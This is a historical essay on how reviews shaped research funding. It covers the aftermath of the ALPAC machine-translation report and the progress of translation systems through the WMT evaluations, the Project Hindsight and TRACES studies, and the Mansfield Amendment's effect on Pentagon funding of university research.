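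The money for computational linguistics is harder to trace. Neither Hutchins nor Liberman records that the NSF created the centres Pierce had asked for, though this is weak evidence about the NSF's budget. Liberman became a leading figure in the field, yet when he reread the report in 2008 he found that he had forgotten, if he had ever known, that it made a strong case for linguistics. His experience suggests that people remembered the recommendation that saved money better than the one to spend money on linguistics.

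### The Air Force asks again

Four years after the report, the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center in New York State, which had paid for some of the earlier work, commissioned another review, asking the Texas group whether "fully automatic high quality translation" was a reasonable long-term aim for research. The phrase came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and early MT researcher who had become one of the field's sharpest critics. By high quality he meant the standard of an average human translator, who also makes mistakes.

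In 1971, Lehmann and Stachowitz published *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, prepared with the help of 20 consultants. They found that computers were no longer a serious obstacle, because programming had improved and storage had become fast enough to look up words as quickly as earlier machines had looked up the main rules of grammar. The remaining obstacle was language itself, so all their recommendations concerned linguistic research. They recommended support for MT because "quality translations can be achieved in the near future".

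Lehmann and Stachowitz also thought that critics of the field had confused two tasks. A translation of the Bible has to carry a message from one culture to another, and its translators can take years over it. Scientists share much of their culture with the foreign colleagues they read, and they want the text soon. Lehmann and Stachowitz thought the standard of quality should depend on the reader and the purpose of the translation. Zbigniew Pankowicz, who supervised the study for the Air Force, added that perfectionists had probably done as much damage to MT research as the early promises of quick success.

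The argument about readers was good, and the experience at Oak Ridge supported it, but the forecast was much weaker. Lehmann and Stachowitz ran one of the last American MT projects and stood to gain from new funding, just as two members of Pierce's committee had left MT disappointed. They sent a draft to the participants and included their comments except where these did not fit the general conclusions. It is therefore not surprising that they found few striking disagreements, although their abstract mentions a wide range of opinions on the prospects. Their project lost its funding four years later, and nobody achieved general translation of the quality they had in mind for several decades.

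### Recovery outside the United States

Canada and the European Communities needed machine translation, although the committee had found no such need in Washington. Canadian law required the federal government to work in English and French, and by 1973 the Communities had six official languages. A group at the University of Montreal built METEO, which translated weather forecasts from English into French from the later 1970s. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and few sentence types, so METEO could translate them well without solving the general problem. The European Commission accepted rougher translations of a wider range of texts. In 1976 it bought an English–French version of Systran, and its translators used the output as a draft or read it to find out what a document was about.

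In the 1980s researchers turned to "transfer" systems, which analyse the grammar of a sentence, convert the result into a structure suited to the other language, and generate a new sentence from that. Others tried to translate through a representation independent of any particular language. According to Hutchins, large companies and the European institutions used machine translation systems that decade.

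ALPAC's verdict still worried MT researchers in the 1980s. In 1984 Margaret King chaired a panel at a computational linguistics conference at Stanford on when the next ALPAC report was due. Hutchins remembers that researchers had discussed the possibility of another such report among themselves from time to time since 1966. In 1989 the Japan Electronic Industry Development Association surveyed Japanese work on MT in a report billed in its title as a Japanese view of ALPAC's considerations and recommendations.

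The Japanese had reason to see translation as a larger problem than the Americans did. English predominated in scientific journals, and the committee had noted that English-speaking scientists needed translations less than scientists with any other native language.

American officials took a new interest in MT in the early 1990s. In January 1992 a panel led by Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University reported on Japanese MT for the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center, which studied Japanese research for American agencies. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) also began to fund MT research again, returning to a field that the ALPAC report had helped to close. Hutchins treats the panel and the ARPA funding as the point at which the government began to correct its course.

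### Learning from existing translations

In the late 1980s a group at IBM proposed replacing hand-written grammar rules with probabilities estimated from existing translations. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* that maximized P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). P(*e*) is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, estimated from a large amount of English text. P(*f* | *e*) is the probability that *f* would be the French translation of *e*, estimated from pairs of matching sentences. The Canadian parliament, which publishes its debates in both languages, supplied millions of these pairs.

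Statistical systems and other methods based on collections of past translations came to dominate research, and online services brought them to the public. From about 2014, researchers replaced the separate probability tables of statistical systems with a single neural network that reads the source sentence and produces the translation piece by piece. Google began to move its public translation service to neural networks in 2016. Large language models then learned to translate, among other skills, from huge quantities of text in different languages. By 2025, most teams in the field's main annual competition were using these models.

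Pierce's committee wanted linguists to use computers to test their theories, while Lehmann and Stachowitz wanted linguistic research that would serve translation directly. The approach that eventually worked needed far less linguistic theory than either side expected, and far more text and computing power. Pierce came close on one point, when he insisted in his letter that the work had to be done on a large scale.

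Steady American funding after 1966 probably would not have produced good general translation much sooner. The statistical method needed machine-readable translations and computers that hardly existed in 1970, and the countries that continued the research did not achieve good general translation with rules either. They got narrow systems such as METEO, rough but useful systems, and people who knew how to build both, which is roughly what the United States gave up.

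### How good machine translation is now

The best regular evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has tested systems every year since 2006. In 2025 its organisers collected translations from 60 systems and had human judges, mostly professionals, assess the leading systems in 16 language pairs. For most pairs, the judges marked the errors in each passage and scored it out of 100. The organisers chose difficult texts where they could.

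Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found that the best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. The gap varied a good deal from one language to another:

| Translation from English into | Human translation | Best machine translation |
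|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic script) | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

When a machine outscores a human translation, it has outscored only the particular translation that the organisers bought. Professionals produced the human versions, but nobody checked them as carefully as a publisher or a court would, and the judges may have had their own preferences in style. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at nine sets of human translations from the competitions of 2022 to 2024 and found that judges had marked at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of the passages, depending on the languages. The trend is still clear, as the human version scored highest in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three pairs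 from 2024.

The 2026 results are more favourable to human translators. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated them from the organisers' released judgments, which covered 48 systems. Human translation from scratch came first. Human postediting of machine output came second or eighth, depending on whether scores were averaged by document or by passage. The human versions covered only six of the 16 language pairs in the data, so these rankings compare scores across different languages and should not carry much weight. The result still rules out any simple claim that machines have overtaken human translators everywhere.

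Speech remains hard to translate. The systems tested usually worked from automatic transcripts, which contain mistakes, while the judges watched the video. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on documents that came with video or screenshots and 88.6 on plain text.

Languages with little written material are harder still. In 2025 no machine translation into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, scored as high as 10 out of 100, and systems often answered in Swahili. The human translation scored just as badly and the judges agreed poorly with one another, so the test does not show how far the machines lagged behind a competent translator. Many systems asked for Egyptian Arabic produced the standard written form of Arabic instead.

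Automatic scoring, which developers use because human judges are slow and expensive, can miss such errors. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used automatic measures to choose the best version of each. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, nine of them incorrectly. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The measures had given high scores to fluent text without accounting for its language.

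Automatic measures also disagree with human judges about human translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic measure that placed human translation from scratch in the middle of the table, with an average rank of 13.3, although human judges ranked it first. In 1965, Carroll used 36 people with stopwatches to assess translation quality, and a reliable assessment still requires human readers.

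### The committee's claims in hindsight

The committee was right about the quality of machine translation in 1966. Hutchins, its best-informed critic, agrees, and Carroll's results support the judgment even without the unfair comparison with the 1954 demonstration.

The committee's forecast of "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" was also right, if "useful" means a general translation that needs no correction. That was at least four decades away, so Macdonald's estimate of four or five years and the 1971 study's "near future" were both badly wrong. But if "useful" means a text that helps somebody, the committee was already out of date, because scientists at Oak Ridge were reading such texts while it met. The committee's definition of the goal obscured this use. People who needed the gist of a document quickly could use output that failed every test of quality,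 and in time there were a great many of them.

The committee's claim about need has held up worst. It was sound for American officials and scientists in the mid-1960s, but not for the European Communities, Canada, Japan or companies that sold abroad, and it did not allow for the demand that would appear once translation was almost free. Hutchins blames the committee's narrow view for reinforcing an "Anglo-centric insularity" in American research, which he thinks damaged the country's work on other languages while Europe and Japan moved ahead. The committee can be defended as having given three American agencies the right advice for their circumstances, but others read its report as a verdict on the technology. It did little to prevent that reading, since it wrote of "nonexistent need" without saying whose.

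ALPAC's preference for machine aids has held up best. The glossaries the committee admired at the European Coal and Steel Community grew into Eurodicautom, the terminology database of the European institutions, and translators came to rely on software that stores terms and earlier translations. The committee saw such aids as an alternative to machine translation, but a translator's most useful aid is now often a machine's draft. The committee also doubted that correcting such a draft was worth a translator's time. In the passage-by-passage results for 2026, six of the competing systems scored higher than the human posteditors.

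## Project Hindsight and TRACES, two reviews of what research is good for

In July 1965, while Pierce's committee was finishing its report on machine translation, the Pentagon ordered a much broader study of what its weapons had gained from the research it paid for. The House Committee on Appropriations had questioned both the payoff and the management of that research in June, so officials also had a budget to defend.

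Project Hindsight gathered data until 1967 under Raymond Isenson, an army colonel. Officials circulated an interim report in 1966, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the final version, *Project Hindsight*, in 1969. The Pentagon's own scientists and engineers did most of the work, which took about 40 person-years. Pilot studies had persuaded the organisers that contractors would struggle to get information from other firms' laboratories, and that young investigators lacked the experience to recognise what was new in a weapon. Management specialists from Northwestern University and MIT, and economists from RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, worked on narrower questions.

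The NSF paid for a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The two studies used much the same method and reached nearly opposite results.

### How Hindsight counted research

Isenson's teams started from finished weapons because the research behind them had clearly been used. They chose 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two torpedoes, two sea mines, a howitzer, a transport aircraft, a navigation satellite and a night sight. Where they could, they picked systems with an older equivalent.

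Each team then looked through its system for science or technology that the older equivalent had lacked. It asked the engineers who had used each new feature where the idea came from. They named a document or a person, and the team traced the idea back from source to source until it reached whoever had it first. The teams counted "events", each of which ran from the conception of an idea to the first demonstration that it worked. Most events were small, with a median cost of about $60,000 for scientific events and $45,000 for technological events that the Pentagon funded.

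The M-102 howitzer was the simplest case. It was light enough for a helicopter to carry and had about 40 per cent more range than the gun it replaced. The team traced the improvement to five to seven events, including the development of a better steel and a way of welding aluminium. The step from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about 50 events.

The teams spent about three months on each system and usually identified only a sample of the events behind it. They thought they had covered more than 95 per cent of the events for the sea mines but only 20 per cent for the transport aircraft. If the older weapon had used a cruder form of some technology, they traced that technology back only to the time of the older weapon. Otherwise they stopped at about 1945, although they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935.

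Finally, they classified each event by purpose, first separating technology from science and then dividing science into directed and undirected research. A scientist doing directed research starts from a problem and reports to whoever posed it. In undirected research, the scientist observes something, forms and tests a hypothesis, and reports to other scientists. Isenson admitted that these definitions were arbitrary and described only the two ends of a spectrum.

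### What the count showed

The teams documented 710 events, which Isenson divided as follows.

| Purpose of the work | Share of events (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Technology for a planned or proposed weapon system | 41 |
| Technology useful to many kinds of weapon | 27 |
| Technology for a system already in engineering development | 20 |
| Technology with no military aim | 3 |
| Science directed at a Pentagon problem | 7 |
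| Science directed at somebody else's problem | 2 |
| Undirected science | 0.2 |

The figure for undirected science amounts to one or two events out of 710.

The Pentagon had paid directly for 85 per cent of the events but had supplied only about $10 billion of the $16 billion that government and industry spent on science and technology between 1946 and 1963. Isenson concluded that it could not leave its research to other agencies. The inference is weaker than it looks because Pentagon staff were tracing the history of Pentagon weapons, largely through the Pentagon's own laboratories and contractors. Other agencies and industry also did much of their spending late in the period, which left little time for the results to be used in a weapon.

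Isenson tested whether the counting was consistent by comparing two teams' separate studies of the Mark 46 torpedo. One team examined almost 40 per cent more events than the other, and its sample included about 90 per cent of the other team's events. The two samples were also much alike in who had funded and done the work. The test is good evidence that different teams would apply the rules in the same way, but because both teams used the same rules, it could not reveal a fault in them.

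Counting events also missed other ways that universities contributed. The 23 universities that did most of the Pentagon's academic research awarded 25 per cent of American doctorates, but had trained half of the doctorate holders involved in the events. Isenson saw this as a benefit of funding university research, but it may equally mean that the Pentagon funded universities that already attracted the best students.

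Isenson found at least four cases in which other experts had strongly disagreed with an idea that later became a dominant technology, and its originator had to find money elsewhere. He concluded that every field needs several independent sources of funds, and that a strict test of cost-effectiveness would probably have stopped those ideas. By that reasoning, a single verdict delivered to all of a field's main sponsors at once, as ALPAC's was, could leave such an idea without funding.

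The study's fourth aim was to quantify the return from research. Outside economists made no significant progress, and the Pentagon dropped the work. Hindsight therefore shows where the ideas in the weapons came from but not what the research was worth.

### The NSF's reply

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology produced TRACES, working closely with NSF staff. They studied five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas so chemists can study them. For each one they drew a "tracing", a chart of the research events that led to it.

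TRACES sorted the events into three classes: non-mission research, which sought knowledge without special regard to its use; mission-oriented research, which gathered information for a specific application before anyone had built a prototype; and development and engineering. The tracings went as far back as the 1850s. The one for ferrites began with work on crystal chemistry in 1895 and continued through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism to the computers of the early 1950s.

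About 70 per cent of the events were non-mission research. This research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 85 per cent of it was complete by ten years before. A team that looked back only 20 years would have missed most of it.

TRACES had weaknesses too, most of which favoured basic research. Two of the five innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientists, so naturally scientists did much of the work behind them. The researchers stopped each tracing when the innovation appeared, which left out later engineering improvements. Each innovation had its own team to classify events, and the teams had no detailed common rules. Looking back 100 years also nearly guarantees that science will appear in the history of any modern technology. Isenson made the same point about the weapons in Hindsight, writing that if he had counted every use of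 Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events.

### One invention under different rules

A review's rules can greatly change its account of the transistor's history. Physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories built the first transistor in 1947, relying on quantum theory and on an account of how electrons behave in solids that other physicists had largely worked out in the 1920s and 1930s. Hindsight's teams found eight important events in the transistor's history, all at Bell.

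The time window matters most. Hindsight's 1935 limit for science excluded much of the earlier physics, although Isenson thought it "hardly likely" that people ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. If a team had searched back to 1920 and found eight events in university physics, undirected science would have gone from none of eight events to eight of 16. Hindsight's figures suggest that the window was too short for undirected science. Directed science took a median of nine years to reach a weapon's design, while some undirected science took 20 years or more. Much of the science done after 1945 therefore could not yet have appeared in the weapons of the early 1960s.

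How the events were classified matters less. The teams counted all eight as directed research because Bell, a company laboratory, was clearly interested in applications. Under the TRACES definition, a Bell physicist who studied semiconductors with no device in mind would have been doing non-mission research. The transistor work resembles Stokes's example of Pasteur, who sought both understanding and use, but both sets of categories require choosing one. Still, moving all eight events to the undirected class would raise its share of the 710 only from 0.2 to about 1.3 per cent. Even if every scientific event had been undirected, the share could not have passed 9 per cent.

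The choice of cases determines whether a review includes the transistor. When a new missile computer replaces one that already used transistors, Hindsight's rule covers only the improvements made since the older computer, so it leaves out the transistor's invention. A researcher who instead studies the transistor as the innovation, as TRACES did with the electron microscope, will find that much of its history is physics.

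The last rule was that Hindsight counted every event equally. Isenson defended this by arguing that the transistor would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other parts had been leaky capacitors, transformers with huge iron cores and lead batteries. The argument is good for a single computer, which needs all its parts, but it fails for events from 20 different systems, because a way of welding a howitzer may serve one weapon while the transistor serves many. Isenson conceded later in the report that equal weights were valid only within one system, but the percentages in his table combine events from all of them. If each event counted once for every system that used it, and the eight transistor events had each served ten systems, they would count as 80.

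### The dispute over the findings

The argument began in 1966, before the public had seen any results, when a draft of the interim report circulated among federal agencies. The NSF and the White House's Office of Science and Technology objected to what it said about basic research. Daniel Greenberg, a journalist at *Science*, reported that the Pentagon then rewrote the section. The draft had concluded that the contribution of recent undirected research "was very small". In the published text, the contributions of recent science "were greatest when the effort was oriented". This milder wording left out the finding that most concerned the NSF. Greenberg still wrote that Hindsight offered little to anyone trying to justify the Pentagon's large spending on undirected research.

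Isenson and Chalmers Sherwin, the official who had overseen the study, summarised it in *Science* in 1967. Far fewer people read the final report, which contains most of the study's caveats. The Pentagon restricted its circulation until September 1970, and by 2019 it had about 45 citations on Google Scholar, compared with more than 260 for the 1967 article. Isenson wrote there that undirected research had been of "immense value" over 50 years or more, and that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from Hindsight about the long-term worth of such research.

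Later critics have attacked both studies. Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the NSF, objected to Hindsight's equal weights and thought historians should have had a larger role. Lane's *Project Hindsight Versus Traces* (2023) sides with the Pentagon and accuses the NSF of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight's results in advance. The criticism of the NSF's methods is partly fair, given how the TRACES researchers chose and classified their cases. The charge of acting in advance applies only to Hindsight's final report, because the interim findings had been public since 1966. Both sponsors also had an interest in the results. The Pentagon's study showed that its own funding had produced its technology, and the NSF's showed the importance of the kind of research the NSF existed to fund.

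Some later analysts hold that the two studies do not contradict each other, and this is the most convincing reading. Hindsight mostly examined improved versions of existing weapons, while TRACES examined things that were new. Engineers may well make most of the improvements to an established missile, while a new kind of device depends on older science. Hindsight's charts support the claim about improvements, because for most systems the events cluster around the start of development and become less frequent further back. This support is limited, since the rule about older equivalents removed many early events and people forget where old ideas came from.

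Neither study estimates how much a country would gain or lose by changing its spending on basic research, which is what a budget committee needs to know. A technology may depend entirely on physics from the 1920s, but that is no reason to expect as much benefit from more physics research now. Nor does a low count of recent scientific events mean that the country could safely stop producing them.

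### Whether Hindsight changed any budgets

The final report could have been used to justify a large cut in research spending. From the number and cost of the events, Isenson suggested that if the sole aim was knowledge for weapons, the budget for research in mathematics and the physical sciences might be about a tenth of the budget for weapons technology. The Pentagon was then spending about a third as much on research as on exploratory development, the next stage towards a weapon. But Isenson warned against applying his ratio to the existing budget. He thought much of the work the Pentagon labelled research was really technology, in which case the gap between his ratio and actual spending was smaller than it appeared.

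The Pentagon did not adopt the ratio as policy. In its preface, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering wrote that Hindsight and later analyses had not altered its "strong philosophical commitment" to research in the basic sciences, and that the Pentagon would keep requesting money for a broad research programme. This is a statement of intent from a department that needed Congress to approve its budget, so it does not prove that spending on basic research held up.

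Hindsight's effect on Congress is harder to judge. Critics of the Pentagon's university grants could quote the interim findings for three years before Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969. But the House committee had complained about the payoff of the research before Hindsight began, and Congress might have passed the same law without it. To show that Hindsight influenced Congress, a historian would need speeches or budget papers in which someone cited it as a reason for a cut.

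## The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 and the Pentagon's retreat from universities

Congress restricted the Pentagon's research in one sentence of the military procurement act for fiscal 1970, *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which became law on 19 November. Section 203 barred the act's money from going to any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The section became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Senate's Democratic majority leader. Later accounts often give the wrong year. An interviewer in *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007) dates it to 1968, and *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* dates it to 1970.

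The funders of machine translation acted after a committee had reported. With the Mansfield Amendment, Congress acted first, and the Pentagon then had to review every research project it was funding against the new test. Congress's auditors checked that review.

### Mansfield's reasons

Mansfield objected to how much universities depended on military money. *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, published in Physics Today in February 1970, reports that he told the Senate the Pentagon had requested $311 million for fiscal 1970 for the kind of basic research that universities do, against $277 million for the NSF. He called this "a situation that should not continue". He thought the military should fund only research that a reasonable person would connect with its known needs. He suggested reducing the Pentagon's support for academic research to a quarter of the NSF's by the end of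 fiscal 1971. The President and Congress could then decide whether to make up the difference through civilian agencies or let the total fall, which "would not be a national calamity".

This was a drastic target. If the NSF's support had stayed at $277 million, the Pentagon's would have had to fall from $311 million to about $69 million. Even if the NSF had taken over every dollar the Pentagon gave up, the Pentagon would have had to cut its support by 62 per cent, to about $118 million.

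Mansfield's argument was about who should pay for the research, one of the four questions a reviewer can ask about a field. In the statement that Physics Today printed, he did not say that the research was poor or that little of it reached weapons, as critics had concluded from Project Hindsight.

John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told Mansfield that the $311 million included a good deal of applied research, much of it secret, and that the Pentagon did not support more academic basic research than the NSF. He also argued that military laboratories needed direct contact with scientists so that they could spot useful results early and adjust their programmes. Unless the NSF attended military briefings and visited military laboratories, he said, it would be an "unnecessary and ineffective middleman".

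The argument about contact works well for fields such as oceanography and electronics, where the armed forces had problems of their own and people who could use the answers, but it is much weaker for research that no military laboratory was following. The dispute over the figures was partly about what counted as basic research. Foster's deputy, Donald MacArthur, told Physics Today that if basic research meant seeking knowledge for its own sake, the Pentagon did none. He used the term for work whose results somebody else would use to solve a problem.

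### The rule of 1954

The principle behind section 203 dated from Executive Order 10521 of 1954, which gave the NSF growing responsibility for general-purpose basic research and told other agencies to support basic research in areas closely related to their missions. The Pentagon issued a directive to carry out the order but gave no guidelines on how close the relationship had to be. In July 1968 the House Committee on Appropriations complained that the Pentagon was paying for studies of "a myriad of topics", some with little or no apparent bearing on military matters.

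In *Need to Strengthen Management Control Over the Basic Research Program*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, examined how the Air Force Office of Scientific Research had applied the old rule. The office supported about 1,200 projects, most of them at universities, and the auditors looked at 46 shortly before the Air Force began its review under section 203. They found that the office had interpreted relevance very broadly and had not written down why it supported each project. One project they doubted, costing $261,000, analysed English sentences by computer, with possible uses in indexing, summarising and translation. Pierce's committee had wanted more money for this kind of work, but it wanted the work judged on scientific merit and hoped that the NSF would pay. The auditors were asking whether the Air Force needed the work, so they could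 reasonably reach a different answer.

Pentagon officials at first treated section 203 as a restatement of what they already did. Foster's office wrote to Senator William Fulbright that it had long supported only relevant research and did not expect any new type of review. Mansfield replied angrily that Congress does not "enact futile gestures". David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, then promised to comply. On 2 December he ordered managers to describe in writing each project's purpose and its relationship to a military function, and to end any project that had no such relationship.

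Packard also asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider examining the marginal cases. The Academy, which had organised ALPAC a few years earlier, did not want to judge projects by military relevance rather than scientific merit, at least until the Pentagon had made its own decisions. The review therefore stayed with the organisations that had chosen the projects.

### The review of 6,600 projects

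In April 1970 Mansfield asked GAO to find out how the Pentagon had applied the law. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, dated 23 June 1970, reports that the Pentagon's review had no common criteria. Foster's office had told the armed services in December that clear criteria did not yet exist. In April one of its officials told the auditors there should be none, because relevance was a matter of individual judgment.

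Each organisation therefore made its own rules. The Army's research office in Durham, North Carolina, accepted any research that it expected to improve military equipment. The Office of Naval Research gave its staff a list of nine functions, including navigation, weaponry and the "Navy environment", to which they could attach a project. ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, required at least one military application. GAO gives these results:

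| Organisation | Projects reviewed | Projects rejected | Rejected projects with 1970 money | 1970 money in those projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 14 | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 134 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 72 | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0 | none |

The services rejected 434 of about 6,600 projects, or 6.5 per cent. Of these, 220 had 1970 funding, totalling $8.8 million, about 2 per cent of the $379 million available for basic research that year. Most of the $8.8 million had already gone to the researchers or was paying for work in the services' own laboratories. The services cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending.

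In the Navy, six officials reviewed each project in turn, starting with the scientific officers who ran the programme, and the later reviewers rejected many more projects than the first two. In general physics, the first two rejected five of 200 projects, but 47 had been rejected by the end of the review. In astronomy, the first two rejected none of 31, and the Chief of Naval Research rejected 13. He told the auditors that the senior reviewers did not share the enthusiasm of people directly involved in the work, and that he had turned down physics projects several steps away from a naval need.

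Senior officials could also be more lenient. The Durham office had rejected 28 projects with 1970 money, and Army headquarters reinstated 14 of them because it thought Durham had been too strict. An Air Force committee rejected 88 astronomy projects, and the official in charge of laboratories restored 73 of them. He said the committee's members came from other fields and had rejected a project if even one of them thought it irrelevant.

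Two rejected projects show how the test differed from a judgment of quality. The Navy had spent $256,033 over 14 years on animal experiments on whether dietary minerals could prevent cavities. It dropped the work because most sailors did not stay in the Navy long enough to benefit. The Army had spent about $289,000 over 16 years on the theory of Riemann surfaces, a branch of pure mathematics. The Academy had rated the project highly for originality and merit, but the five Army laboratories that accepted it had commented years earlier that it had no direct application to their needs.

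Before the review began, MacArthur said that it was hard to connect a project with a specific military function in one step, but that he "could show it in three steps". Officials told the auditors that nearly any project could pass with the proper phrases. Dorothy Gilford of the Office of Naval Research remembered that every funding request in its mathematics division came to include a statement of military relevance.

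The auditors found the clearest examples of such phrasing in ARPA's files. The agency had spent about $4.1 million on a project at two universities to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists, and planned to spend another $5.5 million. In its statement of relevance, ARPA suggested that the tools could help explain why a few fighter pilots in the Korean War had shot down many enemy aircraft while others shot down none, or help plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes. The auditors thought the work belonged with the NSF, which by law was supposed to support computer methods for research. ARPA's director had told a House committee that the agency had already reviewed all its projects in late 1967 and early 1968 and turned them towards defence. This may partly explain the lack of rejections, but the auditors found several other behavioural projects that seemed to fit the State Department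 or a civilian agency better.

The review had some value apart from the cuts. A senior Pentagon official said that top managers had never before looked in detail at the research they were paying for. GAO's main complaint was that the review lacked common guidance, which would have made the results better and more consistent.

### The weaker test of 1970

The strict test applied only to money authorised for fiscal 1970, which ended in June 1970. Congress replaced it on 7 October in section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970). From then on a project needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function or operation.

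The new wording was much easier to satisfy. It replaced "direct and apparent" with "potential", no longer required the function to be specific, and let the secretary of defense decide whether a project qualified. MacArthur's three steps would now have been enough. But the new section covered money from any act, not only the one that contained it.

In Section 205 of the same law, Congress declared that the government should spend more on basic research and that a larger share should go through the NSF, as Mansfield had argued. The section was a statement of opinion and provided no money.

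The strict "direct and apparent" test was in force for less than a year, so it did not govern military research throughout the 1970s. The softer test lasted much longer. Congress wrote it into the permanent law on military research in 1988, according to the notes to the U.S. Code (2011). A later version, which Justia reprints, requires only that a project be "of potential interest" to the Defense Department.

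### A small cut and a large retreat

According to *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026), the Pentagon's funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. The review under section 203 had affected 2 per cent of one year's budget for basic research, and Congress relaxed the rule within months, so the amendment cannot have caused a fall of that size by disqualifying projects.

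The 2 per cent figure is too low as a measure of the review's effect. The Pentagon paid for most projects in yearly instalments, and GAO pointed out that many of those it dropped would probably have received money for years to come. The 72 rejected Air Force projects that had 1970 money had already received nearly $19 million. The cuts also hit a few fields hard. The Air Force ended 26 of its 27 projects in nuclear physics, and the Navy decided to drop its programmes in fundamental and elementary particle physics. The Air Force had supported research on gravitation from a laboratory near Dayton, Ohio, since 1956, and *A Golden Age of General Relativity* (2016) attributes the end of that support to the amendment. Still, the services rejected only about one project in 15, so even the permanent loss of all of them would not explain most of the fall.

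Ordinary budget cuts also explain part of the retreat. In fiscal 1970 the Pentagon had to cut basic and applied research by 13–15 per cent for reasons unrelated to military relevance, and MacArthur expected this to cost more than section 203. Congress separately stopped all new awards under Project Themis, a Pentagon programme for university research.

The amendment may have reduced research more by discouraging new projects than by ending existing ones. GAO's auditors could count the grants that officials ended, but not the proposals that officials discouraged or that scientists decided not to write. After the law passed, the Air Force required every new project to have a "direct and coherent relationship" to one of its functions. Staff also had to consider whether another agency would be a more suitable sponsor, and to record the answer. An official who had just defended his programme before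 five superiors had good reason to avoid projects that would be hard to justify next time. A small cut could plausibly have led to a larger one in this way, but this is an inference from the rules, and nobody has counted the missing proposals.

Many scientists and students also wanted the military to leave. The Vietnam War had made Pentagon money unpopular on campus, and Physics Today reported that some researchers welcomed the prospect of less military influence. Others worried that if they justified their work as militarily relevant, they would have to defend it to militant students who had been told it was pure research. According to Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, George Gamota, the Pentagon's director for research, said in 1980 that its relationship with universities had been healthy "up through the early sixties", which would mean the trouble started several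 years before the amendment.

Gross and colleagues attribute the decline to political pressures in general. This is the safest description, because the same pressures produced the amendment, the budget cuts and some of the campus opposition. Without section 203 the Pentagon would probably still have withdrawn from much university research in the 1970s, though perhaps more slowly and with less damage to nuclear physics. The eventual fall was close to the 62 per cent that Mansfield's target required if the NSF replaced all the lost money, though he had wanted it by June 1971 and Congress never wrote the target into law.

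### What the NSF could replace

Mansfield's plan depended on civilian agencies taking over the work worth keeping. MacArthur said the Pentagon would ask the NSF or another agency to adopt good projects that failed the test, and would cancel poor ones. GAO noted that the NSF's 1971 budget request included an increase for projects of high merit that the Pentagon and other mission agencies had dropped.

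Some projects already had another source of funding. The Air Force had spent $56,801 on work toward a better rabies vaccine and rejected the work because rabies was not a specifically military problem. The National Institutes of Health had studied the disease for over 30 years and was also supporting the scientist who held the Air Force's contract.

Pentagon funding was much harder to replace in physics. In fiscal 1969 the Pentagon spent $39.2 million on basic physics by MacArthur's count, while the NSF spent about $32 million. The NSF would have had to more than double its physics budget to replace all of the Pentagon's money. These figures leave out materials science and electronics, where the military funded many physicists.

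The change also happened faster than other agencies could respond. *William A. Bardeen* (2026), a biography of the particle physicist, recounts how university groups that lost military contracts rushed to seek money from the NSF and the Atomic Energy Commission. The shortage made university posts scarce for a time. Emilio Daddario, a congressman from Connecticut, had foreseen the problem in December 1969 and proposed spreading the transfers over several years if necessary. He also wanted the Pentagon to focus on applying the rule to the 1971 budget rather than enforce it fully in the little that remained of fiscal 1970.

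### The long-run effects

Gross and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure the retreat's effects. They followed early-career scientists who had Pentagon funding in 1970 and compared them with peers who had none. They also examined whole fields and areas of technology, some of which had depended on the Pentagon far more than others.

The Pentagon-funded scientists were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many moved to industry. Some became more likely to patent. But the country as a whole lost university scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. In technologies related to the lost funding, science-based innovation appears to have declined, and the United States lost part of its lead in fields the Pentagon had driven.

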